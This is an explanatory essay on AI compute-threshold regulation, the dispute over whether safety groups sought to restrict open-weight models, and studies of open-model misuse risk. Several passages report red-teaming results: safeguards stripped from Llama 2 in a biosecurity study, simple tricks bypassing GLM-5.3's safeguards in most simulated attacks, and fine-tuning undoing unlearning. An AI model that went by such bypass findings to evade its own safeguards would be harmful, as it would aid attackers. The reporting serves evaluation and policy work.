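This complaint was wrong about the 10^26 rule but more reasonable as a worry about what might follow. The order's general definition of a "dual-use foundation model" set a size of tens of billions of parameters, which Llama 2 had already reached, although a model also had to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and keep updating them, so a later administration could have lowered the threshold to cover open models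 without going to Congress.

The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and imposed heavier duties. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers may try to show that their model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

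Below the Act's compute threshold, providers of free and open-source models need not prepare most of the technical documentation that other providers owe, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Meta reached that point with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which the usual formula converts to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. So the European threshold, unlike the American one, applied to a leading open model almost immediately, and some of the duties it triggers are awkward for a developer who cannot see who is running the weights.

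### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who made the most thorough objection, had worked with the safety advocates. She led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the model developer Cohere, and had co-written "Frontier AI Regulation" with Anderljung and 22 others. The paper stated that authorship did not mean agreeing with every claim. It suggested compute only as an initial way to identify frontier models, with other features to be added over time.

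Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds governments had chosen were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued mainly that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. Developers remove duplicate and low-quality text from their training data, so a model learns more from fewer operations. New designs can abruptly increase what a given amount of compute achieves, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did after 2017. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute.

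Hooker supported this with scores from a public leaderboard. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size.

This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because it compares models by number of parameters, while the laws set limits by number of operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Falcon 180B used 3.5 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B therefore needed about a fifth of the compute to outperform Falcon 180B, which is still a large reduction for models released about eight months apart.

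Hooker's next objection, which has proved the most important, was that training compute leaves out the computation a model does after training, when it responds to users. A developer can improve a model's answers by having it reason step by step, generate many answers and select the best, or look up documents. Hooker cited estimates that such techniques improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

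She also doubted that anyone could say how much compute was dangerous, because particular abilities do not follow compute as smoothly as average error does. Models' ability to write code improves fairly predictably with scale, but other skills improve erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. Neither the American nor the European rules explained why their thresholds were set at 10^26 and 10^25, respectively.

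The rules also left loopholes, because they did not say how to count the compute for a model made by averaging several others, or for a system that runs several models in sequence. A developer could avoid the lower American threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the total. That threshold also seemed poorly placed, since one protein model already exceeded it sixfold without posing an obviously new danger. A single compute threshold could also penalise multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language.

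Hooker still supported scrutiny of large models. She proposed ranking models each year on an index of several risk measures, including compute, and examining the top 5 to 10 percent. This relative threshold would adjust as models improved and would cover models already in use. But it would always select some models, even in a year when none were dangerous, and a company planning a training run could not know in advance whether its model would be selected.

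### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accepted much of this. They wrote that compute predicts a model's average error, average error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk. None of these links is perfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They argued that this was no reason to drop thresholds, and that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for and described the existing rules inaccurately.

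Regulators need a cheap way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk better, but they are expensive and cannot be run until there is a model to test. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, early enough to protect the weights from theft, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute is also hard to game, because using less of it with the same method produces a weaker model. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* correctly warns that thresholds give developers another incentive to economise on compute, but the cost of compute already gave them a strong one.

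Heim and Koessler argued that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it triggers should be. Because training compute is a crude measure, they thought crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should decide what safeguards the developer needs. For the same reason, Hooker's evidence is a stronger argument against caps than against thresholds. A misplaced reporting threshold means that a harmless developer files an unnecessary report or a risky one escapes notice for a while, whereas a misplaced cap makes harmless research illegal. The American order fitted Heim and Koessler's rule well. The EU's duties to reduce risks go further, though Heim and Koessler thought codes of practice could tie these duties to test results.

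They were less convincing about computation used after training. They expected techniques that rely on it to improve steadily, without letting a model skip several generations, and argued that the largest models would benefit too. They thought any weakening of the link between training compute and risk would probably be gradual. Within weeks of their August 2024 revision, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and progress began to depend much more on what happened after initial training.

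### What happened to the thresholds

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the American reporting rule had been in force long enough to show which side was right. The 10^26 threshold remained in use elsewhere, including in California's SB 53. The European threshold took effect in August 2025, still at 10^25.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cited a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years, so a $70 million training run would cost around $18 million four years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Critics who feared that thresholds would burden small developers therefore had a stronger case about the future than about the present. Raising the threshold would spare those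 developers, but training is also becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower it.

Evidence increasingly supports Hooker's view that training compute does not reliably identify the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models were consistently the ones trained with the most compute. That pattern stopped being reliable in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into later stages of training.

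The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied an even clearer case. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Its training used about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption and a thirtieth of the old American threshold. An official who mistakenly multiplied by all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and place the model well above the European threshold, the kind of confusion Hooker had predicted.

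*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation, cheap fine-tuning and computation after training among the main threats to compute-based rules. But R1's training compute was about a third of the European threshold, while a university lab's is hundreds or thousands of times below it. Training compute is therefore still a good way to tell which developers a regulator can ignore, though it has become a poor way to rank the rest. A regulator who relied on it alone in January 2025 would have overlooked R1, then the most capable open model in the world.

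## Did AI safety organisations try to ban open-source AI?

Open-source developers suspected that safety organisations wanted compute thresholds low enough to stop the release of open models. In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a list of organisations and people who, 1a3orn argued, had pressed for thresholds that low. Safety advocates often said that they wanted to restrict only a few future models and had never proposed anything that would have banned existing ones. 1a3orn published the list in reply and called this claim false.

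Few of the proposals on the list explicitly ban open release. But a rule can have the same effect if it requires something the developer of an open model cannot do. Ostrowski (2024), in *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, gives the example of know-your-customer rules, which Microsoft had recommended for AI. A company that sells access to a model can check who its customers are, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. Duties to watch for misuse or to withdraw a faulty model raise the same problem.

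### Llama 2 as a test case

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, while these proposals were circulating. It came in three sizes, and the usual formula puts their training compute at:

- 7 billion parameters: 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP
- 13 billion parameters: 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- 70 billion parameters: 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The largest model scored 68.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects from school mathematics to law. Several organisations used MMLU scores as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be.

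### The Center for AI Safety's comment

In mid-2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, was collecting comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. The Center for AI Safety, which had just published the extinction statement, submitted proposed rules. As quoted by 1a3orn, the rules would have covered any model that met one of three tests: training compute of about 10^23 FLOP, a large parameter count such as 80 billion, or a high benchmark score such as 70 percent on MMLU. Regulators would update the compute figure as algorithms improved, which in practice means lowering it.

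Two of the three Llama 2 models exceed 10^23 FLOP, the largest by a factor of eight. They pass the other two tests, but failing one was enough, so 1a3orn was right about the threshold. Meta had not yet released Llama 2 when the center wrote its comment, but the threshold also covered models already in use. One was Falcon, the open model whose training cost Kapoor and Narayanan had estimated. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

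The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* gave readers a different impression. It said licensing would probably not affect start-ups and open-source developers, since current proposals required licences only for a handful of systems such as GPT-4. The same issue linked to news that a team in Abu Dhabi had built the world's best open language model, Falcon. The center may have meant licences to start at a higher level than the other duties it proposed, but the newsletter did not tell readers that the center's proposed rules covered Falcon.

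Whether the rules amounted to a ban depends on what they would require of developers. 1a3orn concluded that they did, and the newsletter's description of possible licence requirements partly supports this. Companies might have to prevent adversaries from stealing a model, which is pointless if they then publish its weights. They might also have to release models gradually, which is impossible once the weights are public. But an open developer could still meet other possible requirements, such as carrying out internal reviews and writing an incident response plan.

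### The Center for AI Policy's changing thresholds

The Center for AI Policy, a separate lobbying organisation in Washington, was more explicit about wanting to restrict open models. At its launch, it proposed a federal authority to monitor hardware and license the development of frontier models (Center for AI Policy, 2023). A model would count as frontier if it met any one of several criteria, such as scoring 70 percent on MMLU or training on more than a trillion tokens.

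Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so all three sizes would have needed a licence. Critics on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety advocates, objected immediately. One searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2" and found 3,276 models, each of which might need government review. The organisation dropped the token criterion. It also reworded its assurance about whom the rules would affect to say a few large labs "and people working with their models". A commenter replied that these people were a massive community. Of about 15,000 AI preprints posted that year, some 2,000 appeared to be about language models, and users had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times.

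The MMLU criterion survived. The organisation had set the threshold just above Llama 2's score because it saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead. One of its staff, who marked the views as personal, promised to exempt existing open models but wanted to "prevent future extensions of the bar". The organisation thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe, but it was trying to freeze open models at about their 2023 level as a precaution.

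One commenter made a serious argument for starting with a low threshold. If 10^27 FLOP is a dangerous amount of compute with the methods of 2023, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year, then 10^24 FLOP would achieve the same result after ten years, because ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. The commenter thought that useful thresholds would have to be low, but that the organisation should admit that its rules would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. Another commenter expected an agency with thousands of applications for harmless models either to obstruct everyone or to approve everything without checking.

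By January 2024 the organisation had raised its thresholds and made the restriction explicit. According to an interview cited by 1a3orn, it wanted to put models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or scoring above 85 percent on MMLU, in a high-risk category and forbid developers from publishing their weights. The ban would have covered Falcon 180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but not Llama 2, although an American law might not have bound Falcon's developer in the United Arab Emirates.

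In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Its *Release* (2024) lists a new federal agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024), by a blogger who wants strict rules for advanced AI, goes through the text clause by clause. Models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, including every version of Llama 2, would initially face no restrictions. Above that threshold, developers would have to register their plans and test the model every month. Models with dangerous abilities or close to the frontier would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Anyone who trained such a model after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Existing systems would be exempt.

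The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of open models as well as the risks, and ruled out automatic decisions. But it also required them to grade each application on whether the developer could trace how the model was used, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent dangerous modifications and shut it down. Thezvi, who supported most of the bill, pointed out that an open model would score zero on all four, so officials who took the criteria seriously could never approve open weights at this level.

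In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe, the organisation's executive director, defended the bill against Neil Chilson, whom he accused of falsely claiming that it would make all open-source AI projects track their users. He replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly. It would be wrong to say that all projects would have to track their users, because most were far too small to need a permit. But one criterion for a permit to hold the weights was that the developer show knowledge of customers' real identities, and a fee waiver does not help a developer meet it.

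### The other proposals on the list

In 2023, while the European Union's AI Act was still under negotiation, the think tank The Future Society published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blueprint for the Act that proposed several tiers of rules for general-purpose models. According to 1a3orn's quotations from the blueprint, the middle tier covered models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, or scoring 68 to 88 percent on MMLU. The largest Llama 2 model was inside both ranges. Its provider would have had to monitor it continuously and be able to retract it after deployment, which no provider could do after an open release. 1a3orn also guessed, without evidence, that the think tank was behind efforts to ban open models in the EU. The final Act gave most open models lighter duties than closed ones.

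PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, called on governments to require approval for training runs above a certain size, and gave one billion parameters as an example. Every version of Llama 2 is larger than that, as is the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. University labs can train models of that size, so the proposal could have applied directly to academics. StopAI, a group advised by the AI company Conjecture, wanted to eliminate all AI trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, whether open or closed.

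1a3orn also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, head of the non-profit Palisade Research, who called on the government to prevent the release of Llama 2 and wrote, "We need government action on this asap." This was one person's social media post about a particular release, and it contained no general rule.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned proposal that is not on the list, apparently dates from 2023. It would require a licence to publish a powerful model's parameters for the first time, and suggests model size as a simple trigger. It concedes that a licence requirement for modified versions would be unenforceable, because individuals could make them cheaply and upload them anonymously. Because its author is unknown, the proposal is weak evidence of what safety organisations wanted.

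### The proposals compared

No government adopted any of these thresholds as a limit on open release.

| Proposal | Threshold | Effect on open release | Existing models it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | No explicit ban, but some duties that an open release could not meet | Falcon 40B; from July 2023, Llama 2 13B and 70B |
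| Center for AI Policy, launch proposal, 2023 | 70% on MMLU or a trillion tokens, among other criteria | Government licence, which officials could refuse | All Llama 2 models, until the organisation dropped the token criterion and promised an exemption |
| The Future Society, 2023 | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, or 68 to 88% on MMLU | Duties to monitor and retract that an open release could not meet | Llama 2 13B and 70B, Falcon 180B |
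| PauseAI, 2023 | One billion parameters, as an example | Approval needed before training | All Llama 2 models |
| StopAI, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on the models themselves, open or closed | Llama 2 13B and 70B, Falcon 180B |
| Jeffrey Ladish, 2023 | None | Call to stop one release | Llama 2 |
| Center for AI Policy, interview, by January 2024 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP or 85% on MMLU | Outright ban | Falcon 180B |
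| Center for AI Policy, model bill, 2024 | Registration from 10^24 FLOP; permits for the most capable models | Permit criteria that an open release would mostly fail | None, because existing systems were exempt |

### Safety advocates who asked for less

Other safety advocates wanted limits only on models that did not yet exist. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in August 2023, as quoted by Ostrowski, that humanity should decide not to open-source models that can "reliably survive and spread on their own". No model could do that at the time. Anderljung and colleagues had taken a similar position, apart from one option in their appendix.

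Although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field, its staff wrote in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk. They were worried about losing control of much more powerful, autonomous systems, and wanted a precedent for how developers handle the weights of future models.

In its recommendations to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute asked for secure testing of advanced open-weight models in proportion to their risk. It also wanted developers to be legally responsible for taking all reasonable measures to prevent certain kinds of retraining. This could have been a heavy burden, because developers have little control over retraining after release, but a duty to take reasonable measures leaves room for open models, unlike a duty to retract them. In the Foundation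 for American Innovation's *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, its economist Samuel Hammond advised the NTIA, which the Center for AI Safety also addressed, to reserve licences and external audits for the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built.

Some safety researchers opposed the proposals altogether. In the debate over the Center for AI Policy's launch, Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of models at EleutherAI, argued that a group lobbying for safety rules without doing its research first would probably do more harm than good. 1a3orn believed that open models had become vital to safety research and acknowledged that people at some safety organisations agreed.

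### How much of the charge is true?

Several safety organisations proposed rules that would have stopped developers from releasing models like Llama 2. Some of those rules covered models that people were already using, so the reassurance that 1a3orn disputed was false. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described most safety organisations as "quietly neutral" about open models, and the harm to those models from a few policies as collateral damage. That may be fair for 2026, but in 2023 the Center for AI Policy openly wanted to stop open models from improving.

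The charge is exaggerated when critics apply it to the whole safety movement or call every threshold an outright ban. Most of the proposals relied on duties or permits, and some would have let developers argue for release. They were also comments, blueprints and model legislation, which their sponsors often revised within months, and critics did not always notice the changes. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a 2024 attack on the California bill, called the Center for AI Safety's 10^23 FLOP proposal a "de facto" ban. That is a defensible reading, but the article misdated the proposal to 2024. This made a year-old comment look like the center's current policy, when it was actually co-sponsoring a bill with a threshold a thousand times higher.

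These organisations did not want to ban open-source AI in general, let alone open-source software. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, wrote that open source was "under attack" and defended it by citing the success of Linux and the millions of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the proposals on the list would have applied to Linux. Even the Center for AI Policy's bill offered a two-page application for specialised systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. Some of the pressure also came from politicians. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise Meta's release of the first LLaMA, and they later proposed a licensing regime of their own.

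### What happened after open models passed the thresholds

Dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 soon scored above 70 percent on MMLU. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was trained with about 380 times the Center for AI Safety's compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP and scored about 87 percent on MMLU by Meta's figures. It exceeded both limits that the Center for AI Policy had given in its interview. The low thresholds were already far below the frontier when their sponsors proposed them. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, as of April 2024 no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 500 times the Center for AI Safety's threshold.

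Ladish had predicted that Llama 2 was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. No public record ties losses near a billion dollars to the model. People did use generative models for fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent, but nobody has a reliable total for the harm done with Llama 2 alone. As late as August 2026, the Astral Codex Ten essay reported that the industry expected open models to gain dangerous hacking abilities within a year. On this evidence, a ban on open models at the level of Llama 2 would have come years too early to prevent a catastrophe.

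The Center for AI Policy could reply that it had meant to act early and had told its critics it was setting the threshold well below the point of catastrophe. The lack of a disaster does not refute that argument, and is weak evidence about the much stronger open models that followed. But acting that early would have hindered research. Researchers used Llama 2 to study how models represent ideas internally, how to steer them, and how attackers get around their safeguards. Staff at the Center for AI Safety were among them, and their experiments included the 13-billion-parameter version, which was above the threshold in their own organisation's comment.

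In its later recommendations on open weights, NTIA suggested a way to get early warning without such a low threshold. It urged the government to encourage audits of the best closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. Closed models are usually ahead of open ones, by about six months according to the Astral Codex Ten essay, so testing them can show what open models will soon be able to do.

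## How dangerous were open models shown to be?

Every proposal to restrict open models assumed that published weights would help people do serious harm they could not otherwise do. Hardly anyone had tested this assumption by autumn 2023, when two groups published opposing views on it within weeks of each other.

### The positions of autumn 2023

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had so far done far more good than harm. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) They also thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they worried that models likely to appear in the near future might help attackers make biological weapons or disrupt critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should keep the weights of such models private, at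 least until society had better defences.

Seger and colleagues mainly argued that the good record of open-source software does not carry over to AI. When someone reports a flaw in open-source software, volunteers can usually write a fix and users can install it. A flaw in a model takes longer to investigate and may have no simple fix. Nobody can make users switch to a corrected version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards or train the model in new skills. They therefore expected openness to favour attackers more as models improved.

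Seger and colleagues suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, or give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers without handing over the weights. Outsiders could also have a say in how companies develop AI. Seger and colleagues admitted that these substitutes had shortcomings. They also wanted governments to be ready to enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licences.

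The joint statement that Mozilla published that October took the other side. Its 1,821 signatories included Ng and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of licensing, as well as Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. They granted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

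Seger and colleagues had not defended that idea, since they wanted outside scrutiny of the companies too. The two groups instead disagreed about whether experience with software was a good guide to AI. The signatories relied on that experience and cited no evidence about AI models. Seger and colleagues relied largely on reasoning about models that did not exist yet. Neither group measured how much an open model would add to what an attacker could already do.

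### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the danger of open models by their marginal risk, defined as the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or with existing technology such as web search. If an open model gives someone a dangerous fact that is already on Wikipedia, the marginal risk is close to zero.

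The 25 authors included Narayanan, Percy Liang, Stella Biderman and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, so many of them had a professional interest in openness. Their method can be checked without trusting them, though, because it requires analysts to set out each part of the argument. They tried it on the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Lone hackers, small groups and governments might all use a model to search for flaws.
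2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails. They also had a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect systems in several layers, search their own code with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
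4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because most requests to check code for flaws are legitimate and a company cannot easily pick out the others. When they tried a recent flaw on ChatGPT and Llama 2, both models identified it.
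5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models were already improving fuzzing tools and helping to explain malicious software. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

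They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low. The same method gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had already caused clear harm there, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. Companies could limit what closed image models produced, but users easily removed the limits from open ones.

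Kapoor and colleagues set aside the scenarios that worried many safety advocates most, in which an AI system itself takes control, and called them speculative. They acknowledged that their method could not account for risks nobody had thought of. They also said that the method did not weigh risks against benefits, so it could not settle by itself whether a developer should release a model.

### How earlier studies scored

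Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Four of the other six, on phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biological weapons, presented no evidence of marginal risk by the framework's standard. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study with a low grade could still be right, but could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk to society.

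The cybersecurity study was by Seger and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it described the creation of malicious software only in broad terms, cited no incident to which open models had contributed, and made no comparison with closed models or the internet. These objections were accurate but somewhat beside the point for a paper about future models, which could not yet have caused any incidents. Kapoor and colleagues' own reassuring result was about a different threat, the search for software flaws, and they said that malicious software needed a separate analysis.

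The most contentious study was about pandemics. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to pose as attackers and seek help from Meta's release of Llama 2 and from a copy with its safeguards removed. The original mostly refused, while the altered copy gave some volunteers much of the information they wanted. The study had no comparison group limited to internet searches, so nobody could tell how much the model had helped beyond what volunteers could have found online.

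Kapoor and colleagues made this their main criticism. They added that the study did not examine how easily people could get around the safeguards on closed models, or how well controls on laboratory materials worked. They also cited two newer studies that did compare language models with the internet alone, and both found that the models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill.

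The criticism was sound, and it seriously weakened the study as an argument for restricting Llama 2. But the study still showed that the safeguards on an open model were easy to remove, so a more knowledgeable successor would have no dependable protection either.

### What the US government concluded

President Biden's executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. In February 2024 NTIA, part of the department, asked for public comments. The same month, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and campaigners to discuss what openness in AI should mean. Several organisations, including Meta and Hugging Face, cited the meeting in their comments to NTIA.

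A paper from the meeting, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), shows how badly the two sides could misread each other. LeCun and Kapoor co-wrote it. It cites Seger and colleagues as an example of people who see openness as a primary cause of threats such as disinformation and non-consensual sexual images, and would restrict open models in response. But Seger and colleagues had praised the record of open release and proposed holding back only some future models, mainly because of much more extreme dangers.

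In March, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sent the Commerce Secretary a letter with nearly 50 signatories. As Mozilla (2024) summarised it, the letter made four arguments:

- Open models benefit competition, research, civil rights and security.
- Policy should consider their marginal risk compared with closed models, for which researchers at Stanford and Princeton had found limited evidence.
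- Governments should regulate harmful applications of AI and leave the sharing of models alone.
- They should actively promote openness, and national security agencies should not make the policy by themselves.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues did the Stanford and Princeton research. Their co-author Kevin Bankston worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology and spoke publicly for the letter, so the research and the letter were not independent. The letter was right that the evidence was limited, but that did not show the risk was small. Kapoor and colleagues had said that most of the necessary research did not exist yet.

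In its July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restricting them in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be prepared to act. The critics won on the immediate question, but the report's position was also compatible with MIRI's comment to the agency, which was mainly about future models.

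### What open models could do by 2026

For about a year and a half after NTIA's report, the evidence changed slowly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

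The clearest change came in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could turn a software flaw into a working attack without human help. Anthropic at first gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The value of their head start depended on how soon an open model could do the same.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely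 hindered the researchers. One full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the comparable closed models.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so 20 times on average.

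*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, used these results to suggest that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That was a reasonable reading of Kimi K3's results, but the article was about the launch of a stronger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a single test can overstate a model's ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several tests for Epoch AI and still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

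By then, models six or seven months behind the frontier were capable enough to cause concern. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial reason to publish the comparison. But AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, had also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did little to prevent hacking.

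There is much less evidence of real attacks. Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model take actions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this does not establish that open weights made the attack possible. The simulated network that AISI and CAISI used had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm at a real company.

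### How open developers responded

Moonshot tried to limit the danger before release. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Open model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
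| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. The model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was excellent at programming.

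Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the cuts lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. The marginal risk of the release therefore looks negligible if the baseline is DeepSeek's model, but large if it is the Kimi model of three months earlier. Every developer can use a rival's model as the baseline while open models as a whole quickly become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk.

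Filtering training data is harder for a user to undo than training a model to refuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. By contrast, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has reversed the effects of some methods for making a trained model forget. Filtering is a partial defence, since a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model look it up.

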